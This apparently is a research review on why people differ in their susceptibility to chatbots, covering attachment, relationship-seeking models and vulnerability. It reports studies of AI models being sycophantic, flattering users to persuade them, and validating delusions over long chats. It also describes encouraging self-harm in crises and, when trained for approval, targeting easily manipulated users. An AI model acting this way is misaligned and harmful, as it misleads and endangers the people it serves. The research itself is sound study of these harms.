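People differ in how human they find the same chatbot. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, average ratings were 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age until around 50 and then fell. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did light and heavy users of AI.

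Social anxiety may also matter. Li and colleagues surveyed 501 Chinese students and found that the more socially anxious ones tended to think AI was more intelligent, and students who thought so tended to trust it more. Chatbots may appeal to people who fear being judged because chatbots don't judge them. But the students were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether anxiety leads people to trust AI.

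### Parasocial relationships and attachment

The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial relationships in 1956 to describe the intimacy that audiences feel with television and radio performers who do not know them. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because, as Harvard D3 notes, people's relationships with celebrities are one-way, while conversational AI gives them personalised replies. Harvard D3 also describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, rated their AI companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. People who want a close relationship are more likely to download a companion app, so the app may not have caused all of this difference.

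Attachment is a stricter concept. *AI in Psychotherapy* summarises the psychiatrist John Bowlby's 1969 definition. An attached person seeks to be near someone, is distressed by separation, feels safe in their presence and uses them as a secure base from which to explore, as a toddler does with a parent. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some researchers think bonds with AI should meet the same standard. The woman who lost her companion clearly meets the condition of distress at separation. To meet the other three, she would also have had to turn to the chatbot when she was upset, feel safe with it, and go about her life more confidently because she had it.

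Frequency of use is a poor substitute for these tests. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* found a moderate association between frequency of use and attachment (a standardised coefficient of 0.438) in a survey of long-term companion app users in mainland China. With an association of this size, many users could be much more or less attached than their frequency of use suggests. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role in how someone manages their emotions.

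One way to distinguish attachment from dependence is to ask whether a user would accept an equally capable replacement for their chatbot. Someone who depends only on having something to talk to would accept it, but someone attached to that particular chatbot would not. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship might predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. It does not claim to identify a new disorder.

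Some researchers go further and write about addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defined addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Because this definition includes attachment, it can't be used to test whether attachment leads to addiction. In 2025, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues questioned the idea of chatbot addiction, arguing that there was too little evidence that people suffered serious consequences or became unable to function.

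The most vivid evidence comes from people who lost a companion. When Replika removed erotic role play, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Grief and anger alone don't show addiction, since people also feel them when a partner leaves. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, found associations between such disruptions, users' earlier vulnerabilities and their distress, but did not establish causation. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* adds that accounts like these cannot show how common the experience is. Researchers have so far established that some people feel close to chatbots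 and miss them badly, but they have not shown that many users are attached in Bowlby's full sense or that chatbots cause a behavioural addiction.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Experiments that follow people over time can show more than surveys. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which paired text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with one of three kinds of topic: personal (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal (such as how history shaped technology) or their own choice.

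Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were less lonely than text users by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and less dependent by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their topics freely.

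Adjusting for time complicates these results because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it: about 4.4 minutes a day for the text version and 6.2 for the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore leaves out the part of the chatbot's effect that came through time spent, and may compare unusually keen text users with unusually reluctant voice users.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so this finding, like one from a survey, doesn't show that longer use caused these differences.

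Fang and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predicted how people felt after four weeks. Dashes mark pairs for which they report no significant association.

| Characteristic | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High score on the same measure early in the trial | Higher | Higher |
| Stronger tendency to become attached to others | Higher | – |
| Tendency to avoid one's own emotions | Higher | – |
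| Earlier use of companion chatbots | – | Higher |
| Older age | – | Higher |
| Chatbot voice of the opposite gender | Higher | Higher |

Early scores were by far the best predictors of final scores, so people mostly ended the trial much as they began it. Average dependence was very low (1.45 out of 5 after the first week), which left few strongly dependent people to study.

The trial cannot establish that these characteristics make people more susceptible to chatbots, because it had no comparison group that went without one. Someone who avoids their own emotions might have become lonelier over those four weeks even without a chatbot. The result for voices is better supported because the researchers assigned the male-sounding and female-sounding voices at random. However, it came from an exploratory search through many characteristics, which usually turns up a few associations by chance.

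### Models that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, most at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to or subtract from the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1. Adding it made the model joke, disclose things about itself, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, the pattern kept working when users asked the model to behave differently.

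In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, with a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All measures run from 0 to 100, and all differences are statistically significant.

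| Kind of response | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a mind | AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Belief in a mind | AI really is conscious or has feelings | 4.9 |
| Closeness | Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Closeness | Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Closeness | Sadness that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 |
| Dependence | Wanting to consult the model between sessions, or acting on what it said | 2.7 |

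Relationship-seeking behaviour affected closeness far more than dependence, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. Most effects on closeness peaked at a moderate setting, and people liked the most effusive version less. In the researchers' tests of 100 models, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default behaviour to that moderate setting.

At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model, which took extra time, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had had only one session, which suggests that some people were not just being polite. But a goodbye can mean several things, since many users of the coldest model also said goodbye, and 16% of those who did felt worse afterwards.

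Kirk and colleagues were most concerned that people might come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Sadness about the conversations ending grew over the same period. About 23% of participants showed both falling enjoyment and rising sadness. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

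Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign of dependency, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People often feel sad on the last day of a holiday even when they had been enjoying it less. The pattern also doesn't show whether participants could have stopped using the chatbot if they had wanted to.

Using a relationship-seeking model for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed their personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

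### Loneliness among young users

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that in the median country, 33% had used AI for company or as a friend. The figure was 50% among daily AI users. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that in all but two of the countries, the survey was online and did not select people at random, so the percentages may not represent young people in general.

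Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of the British adults they surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. That figure includes people who tried it once, and only 4% did so daily.

Young people who used AI for company had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than those who did not, after adjustment for other factors. For example, if 25% of those who did not use AI for company were very lonely, about 36% of those who did would be. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, as the theory of Epley and colleagues would predict. Chatbots may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Or something else may cause both. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town is likely to be lonely and to have a lot of free evenings. Adjustment can only remove the influence of factors that the survey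 measured.

Kirk and colleagues' trial counts somewhat against the idea that companionable chatbots cause loneliness, since the friendlier versions left people no lonelier after a month. But both groups talked to an AI, and a month may be too short to see an effect. The participants were also adults who had agreed to about ten minutes a day, so the result may not apply to a lonely sixteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot all night.

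### Does closeness make people easier to influence?

Feeling close to a chatbot could increase its influence in two ways. People might give more weight to each thing it tells them, or they might talk to it more, which would give it more chances to influence them.

There is good evidence that humanlike design makes people write more to a chatbot. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name, used informal language, varied its response times and asked friendly follow-up questions. People wrote a quarter of a standard deviation more to it than to the most machinelike version, but it also wrote more to them, which may have encouraged them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points.

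Trust did not follow the same pattern. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. This may be because participants did not see the humanlike version as more competent or intelligent. The average may hide differences between countries. Some humanlike features increased self-reported trust in Brazil and reduced it in Japan, but these results are tentative because each version had about 100 participants per country.

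Few experiments have tested persuasion directly, and their results conflict. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive in Yazan and colleagues' experiment about flood barriers. They also cite research in which people who saw a chatbot as warmer donated more to the charity it was promoting, though this may be because generous people see more warmth in everyone. In Sasaki's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people listened to a persuasive AI alongside a second AI. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded, and most when there had also been an icebreaker conversation. This suggests that a little rapport can strengthen conformity. But greetings, emojis and icebreakers create at most a few minutes' acquaintance, so none of these experiments tests the effect of a bond like the one the woman had with her companion.

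The closest thing to evidence about longer relationships comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. Closeness may have made people more receptive to the idea. But the model's replies over those weeks also included claims of feelings and experiences, so people may have accepted the implication that it was conscious without feeling close to it.

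Surveys cannot settle the question either. Lan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, found that among 538 Chinese students, those who were more attached to AI and trusted it more also used it more for studying. But students may become attached to a chatbot because they find it useful.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to a warm or a cold model for a month and then have everyone hear the same argument on a new topic. Half of each group would hear it from the model they knew and half from an unfamiliar one. If closeness itself increases influence, the familiar model's advantage over the unfamiliar one should be larger in the warm-model group. Kirk and colleagues came close to this design. Half of their participants debated policies with a model that argued in favour, and rated their support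 before and after each conversation. But their main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not whether the friendlier versions changed more minds about policy.

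## Responding to agreement and flattery

The chatbot's compliment to the man with the old boiler did not change his opinions, but it may have made him more confident in his judgement about boilers and fonder of the chatbot.

People with this susceptibility treat agreement as evidence that they are right, and praise as a reason to be more confident. This matters with chatbots because many are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *The Validation Trap*, an essay by Neural Horizons, calls the result "synthetic corroboration". The user seems to have a second opinion but has only heard their own repeated.

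### Surer of the same opinion

Someone who responds to agreement becomes surer of what they already thought, whereas someone who is persuaded changes their mind. A study that measures only changes of opinion will miss this increase in certainty.

Suppose Priya left her flatmate's birthday dinner early to finish some work, and they quarrelled about it. She is 70% sure she did nothing wrong. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which tells her it was reasonable to put her work first, and now she is 90% sure. She would answer "yes" to "Were you in the right?" both before and after, so a count of changed answers would show no effect. But she might have apologised to be safe when she was less sure, and now she probably won't.

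Averages can hide the effect too. Suppose the flatmate thinks there is a 30% chance that Priya was in the right. She consults the same chatbot, which takes her side instead, and her estimate drops to 10%. The average for the two women is 50% before and after, though they are now much further apart. To detect this, researchers have to measure each person's confidence in their initial view.

Whether Priya *should* be more confident depends on how often her adviser would agree with her if she were wrong. By Bayes' rule:

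new odds = old odds × P(agrees if she is right) / P(agrees if she is wrong)

Her old odds of being right are 70 to 30. Suppose a frank friend would agree with her 77% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong. The friend's agreement multiplies her odds by 3.85, which raises her confidence to 90%. If a chatbot would agree 90% of the time in either case, its agreement, like its fluency, is no evidence that she is right, so she should stay at 70%.

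### Confirmation bias, self-enhancement and liking

Psychologists have studied at least three tendencies that could make agreement and praise effective.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe Peter Wason's 1960 experiment on it. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. People who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, which did fit the rule. But the rule was just "increasing numbers", so they would have learned more from trying a set such as 1-2-3. Testing cases that one expects to fit is often sensible, but it misleads people when the truth is broader than their guess.

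Self-enhancement is a tendency to see oneself in a flattering light. When Ola Svenson surveyed drivers in 1981, a large majority of the American drivers rated themselves more skilful than the typical driver in the group. Someone who already thinks well of their own judgement has little reason to question a compliment about it.

People also tend to like those who like them. In a 1959 experiment, Carl Backman and Paul Secord told members of new discussion groups that certain other members would probably like them, and people at first preferred those members as partners. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that people can respond as favourably to compliments from a computer as to compliments from a person.

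Confirmation bias and vanity can each occur without the other. A modest person, for example, may look only for evidence that supports their view. Chatbots can also agree with someone without praising them, or praise them while disagreeing.

Sun and Wang separated the effects of agreement and praise in an experiment in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Shifting towards the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced it when the tone was complimentary, apparently because the combination seemed inauthentic. People may therefore be more susceptible to agreement when it comes without compliments. The experiment covered only one topic and relied on participants' own reports of their trust.

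### Examples chosen to fit

Agreement can mislead even someone who has none of these biases. Batista and Griffiths consider a person who forms a hypothesis from an initial clue, tells a chatbot about it and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased source would supply examples typical of the world as it is. If the person assumes the chatbot's examples are unbiased, sound reasoning will make them more confident with each one.

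Suppose the clue makes rule A 60% likely and rule B 40% likely, and 60% of people tell the chatbot that they suspect A while the rest suspect B. After a few well-chosen examples, the first group is surer of A and the second is surer of B. But the average probability that people give to A is still 60%. In symbols:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is the first clue and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. The group as a whole has learned nothing, though nearly everyone in it feels better informed.

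Batista and Griffiths tested this by having 557 people play a version of Wason's game with GPT-5.1. The rule in this version was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw a new set of numbers before each of three guesses and rated how likely each guess was to be correct.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
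| Left to the model | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a version told to confirm people's guesses. People using it became 5.4 points more confident, although about 94% of them hadn't found the rule. People who saw random examples became 57 points less confident, mostly because the examples showed them that their guess was wrong. The difference between the two groups was therefore 62 points, much more than the increase alone.

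That difference may be somewhat inaccurate, because 16% of people who saw random examples gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. The game was also abstract, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Most early research on sycophancy looked at factual claims, such as whether a model would agree that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

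Researchers tested 11 models on 11,587 descriptions of behaviour and requests for advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

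The 49% figure combines three sets of material:

- **General requests for advice.** People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so 48% more. This is probably a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.
- **Quarrels from a Reddit forum** where users ask whether they behaved badly. Models cleared the user in 51% of cases in which the forum had found them in the wrong.
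- **Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts**, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models endorsed 47% of them.

The first and third figures leave out replies that took no clear position. For the typical model, 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice remained. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had selected posts that the forum condemned. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), models had to answer these posts with one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have cleared half of the users. The 51% figure shows that models often missed wrongdoing that people saw, but it is weak evidence that the models favour the user.

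Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models seem to flatter less, but they still agree a lot. In Jones and colleagues' experiments on advice, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, on the same questions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on questions about language research. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, it was accurate 60% of the time. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised its accuracy to 82%, which means much of the sycophancy is avoidable. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

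### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how validation affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table compares the supportive replies with the critical ones. Most ratings run from 1 to 7, and trust ratings run from 0 to 7.

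| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Real dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
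| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller in real disputes, perhaps because participants knew more about their own quarrels than a chatbot could. Willingness to repair the relationship included being willing to apologise, try to improve the situation and change one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism.

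A friendly tone made no difference to these judgements. Telling participants that a human had written the reply also made no difference, although they trusted the supposed human more. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason they made people less willing to apologise.

An important limitation of these experiments is that the live one had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after support and about 4.2 after criticism. If a neutral conversation would have left them at 5, criticism would account for most of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say that people often took "neutral" replies as support.

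In the main study of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. They were also no more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who had a neutral one.

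Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with a chatbot. The chatbot's sycophancy did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, but people were more likely to lose confidence with the version that put accuracy first than with the unmodified model.

So criticism may lower people's confidence more than agreement raises it. But Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Even if agreement doesn't raise Priya's confidence, it can harm her by replacing a conversation with someone who would have challenged her.

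There is firmer evidence that people like being agreed with. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity. In the three-week study, sycophantic conversations left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than neutral ones (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. Making a chatbot more sycophantic may add little to its appeal, though. Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the unmodified model, but rated the openly sycophantic versions no higher than the unmodified one.

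### Flattery in the service of an argument

A chatbot can also flatter someone to change their mind. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label 14 features of the 3,563 conversations in their experiments, such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and flattery. They then examined which features were associated with success in conversations where an AI advisor and a participant disagreed.

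Flattery was associated with 1.55 times the odds of persuading the participant. If an advisor would succeed 70% of the time without flattery, an odds ratio of 1.55 corresponds to a success rate of about 78% with it. The ratio rose to 1.83 when the researchers took the other features into account, and to 2.49 when they looked only at flattery in the advisor's opening message.

This does not prove that flattery persuades people, because the advisors chose when to use it. A model may praise someone who is already starting to agree, and the advisors did flatter people more when there was no disagreement to overcome. Looking only at the opening message reduces this problem, since the participant has had less time to change their mind. Jones and colleagues also accounted for the length of the participant's own first message, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it disagreed or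 probed, but they could not account for everything in that message. For example, someone who writes "I guessed A, but I'd love to know why it might be B" is easy to compliment and probably easy to persuade.

An experiment could settle whether flattery makes an advisor more persuasive by randomly assigning the same advisor to flatter some participants and not others. The closest evidence so far suggests it does not, since warmth that included praise made Yazan and colleagues' assistant *less* persuasive.

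### Technological folie à deux

The most serious concern is that a sycophantic chatbot could help turn a passing suspicion into a delusion, a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, named their account after a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They propose that it happens as follows:

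1. A user tells a chatbot about a suspicion.
2. The chatbot validates it, partly because its training rewarded replies that human raters liked, and people tend to like agreement.
3. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and expresses the belief more strongly.
4. The stronger statement becomes part of the conversation, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

Repetition can make this effect powerful. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are spying on him. If he gives each supportive reply the weight that Priya's frank friend deserved, four replies will raise his estimate to 30%, 62%, 86% and then 96%. He is counting one source four times, and it is repeating what he told it.

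Dohnány and colleagues argue that the loop could affect anyone but is more dangerous for people with certain mental illnesses, such as psychosis, in which people may form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolation adds to the danger because it leaves fewer people to disagree.

Simulations suggest that such a loop is possible. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with varying levels of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons perfectly but does not know that the chatbot is sycophantic. Even this user sometimes became convinced of something false, more often when the chatbot tailored its falsehoods to the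 user's beliefs than when it made things up regardless of them. Neither simulation involved real people, so they do not show that the loop occurs in practice.

### The chat logs of 19 users

In a Stanford-led study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in the logs.

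More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (the figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80%). In 37.5% of them, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as very important, for instance by saying that an insight could be worth billions. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Common themes were conscious AI and supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel.

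The logs support the part of the proposed loop in which chatbots follow users' lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. But people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send such messages, so the messages may not have prolonged the conversations.

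In these cases, chatbots validated delusions over long periods and sometimes failed people in a crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm about 10% of the time. One participant died by suicide.

The chat logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the study had no comparison group of users who stayed well, and chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with them. The most common forms of sycophancy in the logs included summarising what the user had said, which a chatbot might also do in an ordinary conversation, such as one about planning a holiday. Some of these people might have become delusional without a chatbot, and the logs contain no diagnoses or medical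 histories that could help determine this.

According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, OpenAI responded that the cases were selected because they involved harm, and that they did not reflect typical use or its newer models. The point about selection is fair. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, but about 12% were with GPT-5. Moore, Anthis and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in those too, though they had too little data to compare the two models. To find out how often agreement ends in such harm, researchers would need a random sample of conversations, including those of people who came to no harm, and only the companies have those records.

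## When susceptibility becomes vulnerability to harm

Rosa does most of what her chatbot suggests. When she asks it what to do with a small bonus, it recommends paying off her credit card before adding to her savings, and she pays off the card that evening. The advice is sound, and she could have afforded the loss if it had been bad.

Karel distrusts chatbots and likes to argue with them. But he is three months behind with his rent, the court needs a form from him by midnight, and the free advice centre doesn't open until Monday. He asks a chatbot how to fill in the form. He doubts the answer but can't check it, so he follows it, even though he could lose his flat if it is wrong.

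Karel is in far more danger than Rosa, although a questionnaire on trust or persuadability would identify Rosa as the one to worry about. Vulnerability requires a real prospect of harm as well as susceptibility, and Rosa has little to lose. The chatbot influenced Karel too, since he would have filled in the form differently without it, but this was because of his situation rather than his temperament.

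A rough calculation shows how far susceptibility and danger can come apart:

expected loss = P(follows the advice) × P(advice is wrong) × loss if it is wrong

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time. Rosa follows 90% of its advice, and following wrong advice would cost her £50, so her expected loss per piece of advice is 0.9 × 0.1 × £50 = £4.50. Karel follows only 30% of its advice, but following wrong advice would cost him £10,000, so his expected loss is £300.

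This leaves out what would have happened without the chatbot. If Karel would otherwise have guessed and been wrong half the time, the chatbot protects him. A company that stopped its chatbot from talking to people in debt would then leave him worse off.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Research ethics and consumer law have traditionally identified vulnerable people by group, such as children, the ill, the old and the poor. The Belmont Report, which set out principles for American research ethics in 1979, mentions racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. The advantage of such lists is that they are easy to apply, since a company can check a date of birth much more easily than it can find out whether someone is desperate.

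A list of vulnerable groups that includes everyone over 65 covers a retired judge practised at reading contracts but misses a forty-year-old whose husband died last week. Age has also been an inconsistent predictor in chatbot research, since it predicted dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial but not false memories in Chan and colleagues' experiment. Protecting a whole group may also mean denying its members help that most of them could use safely.

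The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that vulnerability comes in layers and is not a label. In her account, nobody is vulnerable just because they belong to a group. A woman in a country that restricts her reproductive rights has one layer of vulnerability, and poverty or illiteracy would add others. Layers can also disappear. Karel's debt is one layer and the closed advice centre is another, but the second will go away when the centre opens on Monday morning.

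A mental health crisis can make someone more vulnerable within hours, and their medical history would give a company little warning of a first crisis. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) describes 2025 Stanford research which found that chatbots often could not properly support people who expressed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and that some responses risked making the crisis worse.

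The list of a person's layers of vulnerability can be endless. Luna responded to this problem in 2019 by giving priority to layers that trigger others. For example, an eviction might lead to Karel losing his job. This helps, but a company would still need to know a great deal about someone's life to find the layers, and the same knowledge would help a less scrupulous company exploit them.

Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source:

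- **Inherent** vulnerability comes from being human. Everyone has a body that can fall ill, and everyone needs other people.
- **Situational** vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as debt or unemployment.
- **Pathogenic** vulnerability is situational vulnerability that comes from abuse or injustice, or from an attempt to help that backfires.

A companion app that eases someone's loneliness for a year and then shuts down might create pathogenic vulnerability, as might the rule against talking to people in debt. The scheme is useful for identifying who ought to put something right, but less useful for sorting cases, because most belong under several headings. An illness is an inherent source of vulnerability, for example, but the harm it does depends on whether the patient can get treatment.

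Scholars of European consumer law, including Natali Helberger, have argued that everyone who shops or seeks advice online is "digitally vulnerable". Companies design the systems, watch how people use them and can adjust them to each person, so anyone can become vulnerable to a system that learns when they are tired, worried or short of money. There is some evidence that this can happen without anyone planning it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Williams and colleagues in which language models trained to win users' approval learned to target the users who were easiest to manipulate.

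If everyone is digitally vulnerable, though, the term can't help us decide whom to protect first. Evidence is also mixed on whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it knows more about someone. Digital vulnerability seems more useful as a reason to regulate companies than as a way to classify people.

Luna's layers are probably the most useful of these ideas for classifying susceptibilities. Researchers can record each layer separately and test whether it increases the chatbot's influence, the harm that follows, or both.

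### The same advice for different people

A chatbot's advice to pay off a debt faster by spending less on food may be fine for someone with a decent salary but dangerous for someone with diabetes who already skips meals. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such differences matter.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. The questions were based on Reddit posts and contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on money, isolation, illness and access to help. The highly vulnerable clients had several of these problems at once. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic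 user and then for the client in the profile.

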